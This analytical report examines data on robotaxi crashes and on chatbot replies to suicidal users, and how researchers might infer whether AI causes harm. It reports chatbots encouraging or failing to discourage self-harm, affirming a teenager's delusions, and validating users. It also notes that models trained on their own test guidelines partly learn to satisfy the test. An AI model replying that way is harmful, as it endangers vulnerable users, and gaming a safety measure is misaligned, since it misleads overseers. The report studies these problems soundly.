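Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage either. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving a single vehicle was also much smaller. These differences suggest where automated driving may be strongest, but a crash type's share can also fall because other types have increased.

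Comparisons like these depend on how each company fills in its crash reports. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo lists the driver as "None", while Cruise listed a remote operator. A search for "None" returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, which an analyst could mistake for data on the whole industry.

Counting crashes that end in a tow has a similar problem. The automated vehicle alone was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle alone in 159. Companies often tow a car that can't continue by itself, even if the damage is slight. If a company learned to restart its cars remotely, the number of crashes with a tow would fall even if the crashes were just as severe.

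### Keeping up with larger fleets

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) quotes IIHS president David Harkey as saying that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The study, published in July 2026, covers crashes only to the end of 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it had driven by June 2026. Reading every crash description will become impractical as fleets grow.

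Jang used a language model to read the crash descriptions, and it classified 27% of crashes as possibly reportable to the police, compared with the 22% that IIHS found in a similar set. But when Jang made irrelevant changes to the text, such as replacing the company's name, the model's classification changed in about 18% of cases.

The model also relies solely on the descriptions companies write. In 512 reports, another field named a police agency, but the model classed 47% of these crashes as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. In another test, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. If companies began writing shorter or more flattering descriptions, crashes could seem to become less serious.

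Teoh and colleagues recommend changes that would reduce the need for such guesswork. NHTSA would mark one main record for each crash, use standard categories for damage, and grade injuries on the scale police already use. Companies would report their miles every month by location, separating driverless miles from those with a human supervisor. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for every company soon after each release.

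## Chatbots and self-harm, where most of the data must be estimated

American law requires robotaxi companies to report crashes, but no similar rule requires chatbot companies to report when a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. Mengesha and colleagues found no public source that counts conversations about suicide or the share of them that are harmful. They estimated both from an OpenAI blog post, web traffic figures and several assumptions. They concluded that chatbots became safer per conversation between 2024 and 2025, but that the number of harmful conversations grew.

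### The estimate, line by line

The question covers conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful, or *unsafe*, if the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. The question does not cover whether unsafe replies lead to deaths.

The calculation starts with ChatGPT's weekly users and counts 18% of them as American. To include people who use other chatbots, it then divides that number by ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbot websites, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. It uses OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for the share of users who talk about suicide in a given week.

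| | January 2024 | January 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 140 million | 300 million | 850 million |
| Those in the US | 25 million | 54 million | 153 million |
| US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 72 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide per week | 51,000 | 108,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with an unsafe reply | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Unsafe conversations per week | 31,000 | 65,000 | 29,000 |

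Mengesha and colleagues give the first and last totals for all chatbots. The middle total of 72 million is based on the assumption that ChatGPT still had 75% of the traffic. Linear interpolation between these totals gives monthly figures that add up almost exactly to Mengesha and colleagues' yearly totals.

| Period | Conversations | Unsafe share | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
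| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

The unsafe share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of conversations tripled, so the number of unsafe conversations still grew by a factor of 1.7.

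On these assumptions, the yearly total of unsafe conversations rose by about 1.7 million, to 4.1 million in 2025, but the weekly number fell in the second half of that year. It peaked at about 149,000 in July and then fell by 80%, to 29,000 in December. That is slightly fewer than in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. If use and safety had then stayed at their December levels, 2026 would have had about 1.5 million unsafe conversations.

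Mengesha and colleagues used uncertainty factors of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". With those factors, the 2025 rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1.73 times the 2024 rate, so it may have fallen sharply or risen substantially.

These margins don't fit the estimate, because the classifier treats harm and exposure as separate measurements, while the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the unsafe share. If the estimated number of users is 50% too high, both figures are 50% too high and the rate stays the same. The fall in the rate therefore depends entirely on the unsafe shares of 60%, 20% and 8%.

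### What OpenAI measured

The 0.15% and most of the evidence on unsafe replies come from several measurements in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company published the post in October after updating GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August.

| Figure | What it measures | Conversations | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% of weekly users | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Real ones | OpenAI's detection system |
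| 0.05% of messages | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Real ones | OpenAI's detection system |
| 65% fall | Replies that don't fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, compared with August's GPT-5 | Real ones | Not stated |
| 52% fall | Undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | 630 replies in difficult conversations | Clinicians |
| 77% to 91% | Replies that meet the guidelines, August's GPT-5 and the update | More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | Software |

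The 0.15% is a share of users, so someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide every night counts only once a week. It also leaves out people who mention suicidal thoughts without any sign of a plan or intent, although Mengesha and colleagues' question includes them. For both reasons, their totals of 4 million and 12 million conversations may be too low.

False alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning, and that the detector finds 800 of them. If it also flags just 0.07% of everyone else, it adds about 700 people who were never at risk, such as novelists researching a scene. It then flags 0.15% of all users, almost half of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in method can greatly change its figures.

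The scores for replies also measure more than whether a reply encourages self-harm. A reply fails if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, which include directing people to crisis helplines, so a kind and sensible answer might fail for leaving out the helpline. OpenAI uses the same guidelines to train its models, so a higher score partly shows that a model has learned to satisfy the test.

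Even experts often disagree about these replies. OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Software can apply one standard more consistently, but someone still has to choose that standard when clinicians disagree.

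### One company's share, applied to every chatbot and every month

OpenAI measured the 0.15% rate in the autumn of 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month from January 2024. No earlier measurement exists to check this against. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see the scale of users' disturbing conversations, and that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

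If the estimate that 0.15% of users talked about suicide in 2024 is wrong, the harm rate stays the same, but the trend in total harm could reverse. If the share was only 0.10%, there were 1.6 million unsafe conversations in 2024, and the total grew about 2.5-fold by 2025. If the share was above 0.26%, the total fell. The share could have changed that much between the two years, because the early users of a new technology differ from the hundreds of millions who follow.

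The number of users is doubtful too. The estimate for December 2025 is 243 million Americans, nearly as many as the 249 million American adults who use the internet. Some people must be counted more than once because they use several chatbots. This is common among teenagers. In a Pew survey described in Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*, 64% said they used chatbots, but the shares who used ChatGPT (59%), Gemini (23%) and Meta AI (20%) add up to 102%.

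The question is about conversations, so someone who confides in both ChatGPT and Gemini should be counted twice. But if she asks Gemini only about recipes, the calculation assigns her a risk there that she doesn't have. As more people add a second or third chatbot for everyday tasks, this error grows and exaggerates the rise in exposure.

In one survey, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice the share in 2024. This supports the view that conversations about suicide increased. It is compatible with a tripling but can't confirm one, because the figures count people rather than conversations and cover every health topic.

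Other companies' chatbots may also carry a different risk. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had only 45 million monthly users in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues note that such services are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users think. They suggest analyzing teenagers or these services separately, since most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers.

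News reports can't supply the missing data. A search of the OECD's incident monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots and self-harm, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Hard test cases and ordinary conversations

The fall in the unsafe share from 60% to 8% is based largely on tests. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it states that the error rates don't represent average use. Mengesha and colleagues applied such rates to all conversations about suicide, which probably makes their totals much too high. If chatbots fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in the tests, there were about 400,000 unsafe conversations in 2025, not 4 million.

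An error of that kind distorts the trend if it differs between the two years, as it can when a model improves on hard cases but gets worse on ordinary ones. In the hypothetical example below, one conversation in ten is as hard as the tests.

| | Unsafe in hard conversations | Unsafe in ordinary conversations | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |
| New model | 8% | 8% | 8.0% |

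The test shows an 87% improvement, while users receive slightly more unsafe replies than before. Companies have good reason to test hard cases, which can reveal failures too rare to study in a random sample. But the results can't show how often users receive unsafe replies.

The 65% fall that OpenAI reports in real conversations is better evidence. It roughly matches the estimate's step from 20% to 8%, a fall of 60%. However, it only compares two versions of GPT-5, released less than three months apart, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind the percentage. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both 65%, but the first leaves ten times as many people with a bad reply.

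The larger drop, from 60% to 20%, comes from replacing GPT-4o with the first version of GPT-5, and the post contains no figure from real conversations for that change. Mengesha and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave some results only as charts or relative changes. They also had no data on models before GPT-4o, so they applied GPT-4o's rate to all of 2024.

The clinicians found 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than the estimated 87%. If the update alone cut bad replies by 60%, a total fall of 52% would mean that the first GPT-5 gave about 20% more bad replies than GPT-4o. The 60% and 52% figures come from different conversations and judges, so they don't show that the first GPT-5 was worse, but they give little support to the assumption that bad replies fell by two-thirds in August 2025.

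Some outside evidence suggests that newer models respond better. The Khaleej Times article, as copied on the MIT Media Lab's website, reports that researchers at the lab found a newer model significantly improved in simulated mental health crises. The test used simulated users, so it supports the direction of the change but not its size among real users. The lab had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users.

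### Changing two assumptions

Two of the weakest assumptions are that every chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT improved by as much as 87%. The second row of the table replaces the first assumption and assumes that a third of the conversations from August 2025 were on other chatbots, which stayed at 60% unsafe. The third row replaces the second assumption with the clinicians' figure, so ChatGPT and all other chatbots go from 60% to 29% unsafe in August and stay there.

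| Assumption | Unsafe conversations in 2025 | Harm rate compared with 2024 | Total compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 million | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Other chatbots didn't improve | 5.2 million | 0.70 | 2.2 |
| Improvement of 52% instead of 87% | 5.2 million | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| Both changes | 6.0 million | 0.81 | 2.5 |

The harm rate falls and the total rises in every row, so the direction of the result stays the same, but the earlier confidence is no longer justified. With either change alone and the same uncertainty factors, the method of Mengesha and colleagues gives "unclassifiable" a weight of about 55%. With both changes, the weights are about 71% for "unclassifiable", 19% for "mitigating" and 10% for "escalating".

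All four rows still assume that results on hard cases carry over to ordinary conversations, because there is no public data for varying that assumption sensibly. ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users most likely improved in late 2025. How much they improved, and whether chatbots as a whole improved too, is mostly guesswork.

### The figures from 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes giving ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations, because a question that looks harmless alone may be alarming after what the user wrote last week. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies increased by 50%. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, they increased by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

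These percentages have no published starting point. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, which cuts unsafe replies by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three-quarters. Safe replies can't exceed 100%, so the model must have been safe in at most two-thirds of the long conversations before the change.

Seven months earlier, OpenAI had estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT probably didn't deteriorate that much over the winter. The newer test was built around risks that only become clear over time, so there is a break in the series. OpenAI had warned in October that its future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. The May post doesn't update the 0.15% or the rate of bad replies in real conversations, so it can't be used to continue the series that Mengesha and colleagues started.

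The best outside evidence from 2026 concerns teenagers. In August, OpenAI launched a mode with extra protections. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the mode applies automatically to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if ChatGPT detects signs of danger.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests.

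In the new mode, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, across several mental health conditions. Some protections had become worse since the launch. Others worked. *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* (The News International, 2026) reports that ChatGPT did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. The testers also registered some accounts as adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. None of these accounts switched to the teen mode over many days of testing, so a teenager who registers as an adult may never receive its protections.

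Repeating the same prompts makes this a better comparison than most, but the result also reflects any other change OpenAI made to ChatGPT during those weeks. The testers wrote the prompts, so the quarter of referrals that were missed is a failure rate on the institute's test, just as the 9% in October was a failure rate on OpenAI's test.

The parental alerts caused the sharpest disagreement. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced any. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports the overall count. Many prompts came from the same account and a single alert could cover a whole conversation, so dividing alerts by prompts (0.4%) doesn't give the share of emergencies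 the system catches.

OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, also includes the institute's answer that none of the accounts produced a prompt alert, including those that had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right about most of the tests, a delay of hours matters to a family that links its accounts during a crisis.

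On the day the institute published its findings, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. They average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Among a million teenage users, 2% would be 20,000 people. The average is little help in measuring self-harm, since many of the users in the reported suicides had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

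The report also gives a rare figure for a safeguard in real use. When ChatGPT suggested a break, nearly half of the teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI believes this shows the reminders are working. But many chats would have ended in those five minutes anyway. OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a random group of users and comparing them with the rest.

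OpenAI staff also review some conversations themselves. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of messages and can't keep up. The number of crises the group finds, like the number of account bans, is a poor measure of harm.

### A data release that would replace the guesswork

OpenAI already has most of what it would need to publish a reliable trend. It detects signs of suicidal intent in real conversations, and it describes on its alignment research blog how it uses AI judges to find faulty replies across millions of conversations. It would still need a representative sample, outside judges and a commitment to measure the same thing every time.

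A quarterly release could work as follows:

1. The company draws a random sample of one million US accounts that were active in a fixed week.
2. A classifier that stays the same from quarter to quarter flags conversations about suicide or self-harm.
3. Clinicians whom an outside body has chosen read the flagged conversations, with names removed, and judge whether the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.
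4. The company publishes the number of accounts sampled, conversations flagged, conversations the clinicians confirmed, and unsafe replies, along with its total number of active US accounts.

If 0.15% of the sampled users had such a conversation, the clinicians would have about 1,500 to read. With an unsafe share of 8%, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, and a fall to 6% in the next quarter would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The team would read far less than if it searched for every crisis, because a sample only has to be representative.

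Teenagers would need a larger sample of their own. If they made up 5% of the flagged users, there would be only 75 conversations to judge, and the margin of error would grow to about six points. The company could sample teen accounts at a higher rate and reduce their weight in the overall figure, as the CPSC does with its hospitals. The sample should also include people who have opted out of training. OpenAI lets parents opt their children out, so leaving out those accounts would probably exclude the families who supervise their children's use of ChatGPT most closely.

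Clinicians should also read some conversations that the classifier did not flag, especially those it nearly flagged, to estimate how many it misses. They shouldn't know which model wrote a reply or when. Each batch could include conversations from earlier quarters, so that the outside body can check whether the clinicians have become stricter. Because clinicians agree only about 75% of the time, at least two should judge each conversation, and a third should decide when they disagree.

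The company would have to keep the classifier and the clinicians' judgements out of training. Otherwise each new model would learn to satisfy this measure, and the unsafe share could fall without any benefit to users. The company should also assess whole conversations and link those of the same user, since the May results suggest that some of the worst failures happen when the model misses what a person said earlier.

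For teen accounts, the release could include how many conversations the clinicians thought warranted a parental alert, how many produced one, and how long the alerts took. Grouping these figures by how long the accounts had been linked would show whether OpenAI or the Youth AI Safety Institute is right about the delay. When OpenAI announced the new protections, Torney and Radesky asked for evidence that they work, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

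Other companies would have to publish the same figures under the same definitions. If only OpenAI did, it would look more dangerous than competitors who publish nothing, which would give it a reason to stop publishing. Its figures could also improve because people in distress had moved to another chatbot. California's law on companion chatbots requires only a count of referrals to crisis services, so it won't solve these problems.

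## Deciding whether AI caused the harm

Even if every AI company published the quarterly figures proposed above, they would show how often chatbots reply badly to suicidal users, but not how many people die as a result. That is a question about cause, and someone who blames AI for a harm may be making any of three claims:

- AI was present. The victim used it, or someone used it on the victim, before the harm occurred.
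- AI contributed to this case. Without it, this harm would not have happened or would have been less serious.
- AI raised the number of cases. More people came to harm than would have if the AI had not existed.

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who killed herself in February 2025, illustrates the difference between AI being present and AI contributing to harm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that months later her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with a ChatGPT "therapist" on her laptop. Her mother believes that ChatGPT contributed by keeping her daughter from opening up to people who could have helped. But ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line, and nobody knows whom she would have told without a chatbot. Even knowing whether ChatGPT contributed to her death would not show whether chatbots make suicide more common.

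Published records sometimes attribute harm to AI when the underlying research has not shown that AI caused it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, concerns a study of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. The monitor's software labelled it an incident on the grounds that chatbot use had "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The researchers had searched clinical notes for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the researchers stress that they did not show a direct causal link, and they also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped them.

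### How many users would die if chatbots had no effect

In the United States, 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024, according to Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*. Their provisional figure for 2025 is almost the same, and later data in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put that year nearly 250 higher. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots every week. If chatbots had no effect at all, and their users died by suicide as often as everyone else, the number of deaths among weekly users would be:

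49,000 × 0.52 ≈ 25,500 a year

That is about 490 a week. The estimate is rough because chatbot users are younger than average and suicide rates vary with age. But even if users died by suicide at half the national rate, almost 13,000 would die each year.

If one in 20 of these people had told a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, families could find about 1,300 such conversations a year even if chatbots caused no deaths. There are far fewer known cases than that, so they are compatible with chatbots causing many suicides, preventing many, or making no difference.

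Collecting more reports of harm would not show whether AI caused it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them, four of which described a suicide. Everyone in the sample had used a chatbot and had reportedly come to harm. Estimating a chatbot's effect also requires data on users who came to no harm and on non-users, both those who came to harm and those who did not. A suicidal user whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend would not appear in such a study or file a lawsuit. The reports and lawsuits could therefore be the same whether a chatbot prevented ten suicides for each one it caused or prevented none.

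Case reports are better at showing how a chatbot might do harm. Among the 185 reports, 102 described delusional beliefs, and the chatbot had affirmed them in 50 of those. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents learned of this only when they confiscated her phone. Doctors can also judge how much the chatbot mattered relative to other causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main one.

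### The share of harm attributable to AI

Epidemiologists summarise a cause's effect on a population with the *population attributable fraction*, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed, and *RR* is the relative risk, the risk among exposed people divided by the risk they would have had without the exposure. If we set the risk without exposure to 1, the population's average risk is 1 + p(RR − 1), of which the exposure added p(RR − 1).

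The table applies this to suicide, with 52% of people exposed and 49,000 deaths a year. The relative risks are hypothetical.

| Effect of chatbots on users' risk | Relative risk | Attributable fraction | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it by 2% | 1.02 | 1.0% | About 500 caused |
| None | 1.00 | 0% | 0 |
| Lower it by 2% | 0.98 | −1.1% | About 500 prevented |

Either effect would matter a great deal, but neither would stand out in the national suicide total, which fell by about 650 between 2022 and 2024. Examining individual deaths would not reveal the effect either. If chatbots raised their users' risk by 2%, they would be responsible for only about one in 51 suicides among users, and investigators often could not tell from the logs which one.

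For depression, the relative risk can come from real data. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people, of whom 10.3% used AI daily. At least moderate depression affected 32.0% of the daily users and 25.9% of the others. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the researchers found an odds ratio of 1.29. An odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk when the condition is common, and at these rates of depression it corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.2. The attributable fraction would then be:

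0.103 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.103 × 0.2) = 0.02

So daily AI use would account for about 2% of these cases of depression, but only if it caused the whole difference. The survey can't show that, as its authors acknowledge, because depressed people may turn to AI more often.

The same team later looked for an effect over time in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). An emulated trial uses existing data to imitate a randomised trial. The team followed 3,109 adults across several survey waves and compared those who used AI at least several times a week with the rest. On a 27-point depression scale, the frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points less than the others', a difference well within chance (95% confidence interval from 0.94 less to 0.59 more). The attributable fraction could therefore be zero. However, only 16% of the original participants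 returned for the follow-up, and an average across all adults could hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

### Why the overall trend can mislead

The number of deaths that AI causes can rise while total deaths fall, or fall while they rise, as in these hypothetical figures:

| | Deaths caused by AI | All other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
| Year 2, AI does more harm | 1,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
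| Year 2, AI does less harm | 250 | 52,000 | 52,250 |

Fraud works the same way. If banks block more suspicious transfers, the overall fraud rate can fall even as cloned voices fool more people.

Many causes of suicide changed while chatbots were spreading. The United States launched its 988 crisis line in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Scientific American reports on research that found that, after the launch, suicides among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the expected number, a difference of more than 4,300 deaths. If we simply compared suicides before and after ChatGPT's release, we would wrongly attribute any lives the crisis line saved to chatbots.

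Emergency records are also hard to interpret. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues found in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that suspected attempts fell by 7.0% as a share of all emergency visits between 2021 and 2025. The share fell by 20.8% among adolescents aged 12 to 17 but rose among adults over 25. The monthly number of suspected attempts rose slightly, from 13,668 to 13,889, but the overall share fell because people made more emergency visits for other reasons.

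Between 2024 and 2025, the share for adolescents rose from 73.3 to 78.9 per 10,000 visits. This rise is weak evidence of harm from chatbots, because the number of attempts grew by only 2%, and most of the rise came from a drop in adolescents' other visits. The share also rose among children aged 11 and under, who probably use chatbots much less.

### Comparing people who came to harm with people who didn't

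Since totals can't isolate the effect of AI, researchers have to compare people, places or periods that differ in their exposure to it. For rare harms, they usually use a *case-control study*. They find people who suffered the harm, choose similar people who did not, and check how many in each group were exposed to AI. A study of chatbots could compare patients who had attempted suicide with a control group of patients who had unrelated injuries.

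The study would need chat logs from devices or companies, because asking people about their chatbot use could show an effect where none exists. Suppose half of 200 patients who attempted suicide and half of 800 controls had used a chatbot. Doctors and relatives search the patients' phones and find all 100 users. The controls only fill in a questionnaire, and a fifth of the 400 users among them don't mention it, so the study records chatbot use in 50% of patients but only 40% of controls.

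odds ratio = (100 / 100) / (320 / 480) = 1.5

Chatbot users would seem to have 50% higher odds of attempting suicide, although both groups used chatbots equally.

Distress can lead people both to confide in a chatbot and to attempt suicide, so chatbot use could be more common among the cases even if it helped. Complete logs would not solve this problem, but researchers could study only people who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and check whether those who later attempted suicide had received more unsafe replies. This comes closer to measuring a safeguard's effect. But chatbots may also reply worst in the most desperate conversations, so the researchers would have to match people on what they had written before the reply.

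### Comparing each person with herself

Another way to handle differences between people is to compare each person with herself. *PAC-Causal Learnability* (2025) describes the *self-controlled case series*, a method common in vaccine research. The method includes only people who had the harmful event and compares how often it occurred while they were exposed with how often it occurred at other times. Anything about a person that stays the same, such as her sex or childhood, cancels out.

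Suppose 300 people attempted suicide during the same year, and each had used a chatbot heavily for 13 of the 52 weeks. If 120 of the attempts fell in the weeks of heavy use and 180 in the other 39, the relative incidence is:

(120 / 13) / (180 / 39) = 2.0

*Bayesian Multiple Testing for Suicide Risk in Pharmacoepidemiology* (2026) uses a related design for medicines, comparing suicidal events in equal periods before and after a person fills a prescription. Researchers do not yet seem to have tried a self-controlled case series on chatbots, and it might fail for several reasons. It works best for exposures that start and stop, such as a vaccination, whereas many people use chatbots every day. If someone starts confiding in a chatbot because she is in crisis, the chatbot will appear to have caused the crisis. Deaths by suicide are also hard to study this way, because a person who has died has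 no later periods to compare. And since chatbot use is growing, people's exposed weeks tend to come late in the study, so a general rise in suicide attempts can look like an effect of chatbots. *The Symmetric Pair Matching Design* (2026) proposes a self-controlled method that adjusts for such time effects.

*Difference-in-differences* estimates an effect as the change among people who were exposed minus the change among those who were not. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,984 Reddit users who had written about their own Replika, a companion chatbot. The study measured how each person's posts changed between the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. It compared these changes with those among similar people who discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT (5,849 people), voice assistants (5,657) or neither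 (6,770).

The share of posts with suicidal language rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more among the Replika users, depending on the comparison group. Language about loneliness and depression also increased. This is some of the most worrying evidence about companion chatbots, but it doesn't show that Replika caused the change. Someone might download Replika after a divorce that would have made her posts darker anyway, and matching people on their earlier posts can't correct for an event that happened after those posts. A user's first forum post may also come long after her first conversation with Replika, and software that detects suicidal language can't establish whether anyone attempted suicide.

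### Releases, bans and outages

The timing of exposure is more informative when users don't choose it. The petition website Change.org released an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before releasing it in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the delay to estimate the tool's effect, with Australia as the comparison. A chatbot company could release a new safeguard in a few countries first, and researchers could then compare changes in emergency visits for self-harm across countries. Every country's records would have to define self-harm in the same way, and no other change in suicide prevention could coincide with the release.

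AI companies often change a product for everyone at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Occasionally, a change happens to affect only some people. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses the day in February 2025 when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found an immediate 8.7% fall in programmers' output. Some Italians evaded the ban with software that hid their location, so the true effect on people who lost access was probably larger. If a third of users evaded a ban, for example, the measured effect would be only two-thirds of the effect on those who lost access.

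The choice of comparison can determine whether a study finds an effect. Several studies found that people asked each other fewer questions online after ChatGPT's release, with declines of up to 25%. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared control communities on Reddit with communities whose questions ChatGPT could answer, and found no significant change, ruling out a decline of more than 3.4%.

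Chatbot outages could help show whether AI caused harm because they are sudden and unplanned, but they are too short for studying self-harm. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) describes how a failure at the internet company Cloudflare took ChatGPT down in November 2025. The hospitals in Singichetti and colleagues' data see about 19 suspected suicide attempts an hour, or 114 in six hours, and chance alone would move the six-hour count by about 21 in either direction. If half of these patients used chatbots, their attempts would have to change by more than a third for the effect of a single six-hour outage to be distinguishable from chance. Users can also switch to another chatbot. Losing a confidant without warning may be distressing in itself, so the result would not show what would have happened if the person had never had one.

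### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides who is exposed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 of these services. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The longer break had no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

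Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result suggests that AI can reduce contact between people even when they don't treat it as a friend. The evidence is weaker because participants knew which group they were in, and because 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The sample also probably excluded the people most attached to AI, since everyone had agreed in advance to give it up for $40 a week.

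Randomisation also helps show causation only for whatever the researchers randomise. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT. According to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), research by the two institutions found that heavy use went with greater loneliness and emotional dependence, and that a subset of the most isolated participants drove this result. But the trial did not randomise how much people used ChatGPT. Lonely people may have chosen to talk more, and the finding about heavy use is as open to that explanation as a survey finding would be.

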